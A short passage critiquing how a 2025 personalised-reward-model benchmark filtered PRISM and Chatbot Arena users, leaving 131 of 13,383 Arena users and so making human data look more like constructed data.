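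Selecting users can make human data look more like constructed data. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built a benchmark from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots. The researchers removed PRISM pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10% and kept only the data best suited to personalisation. This left 723 of PRISM's 1,500 participants and 131 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 users. A method that does well on these 131 people has learned from real choices, but the test excludes 99% of the Chatbot Arena users in the dataset.
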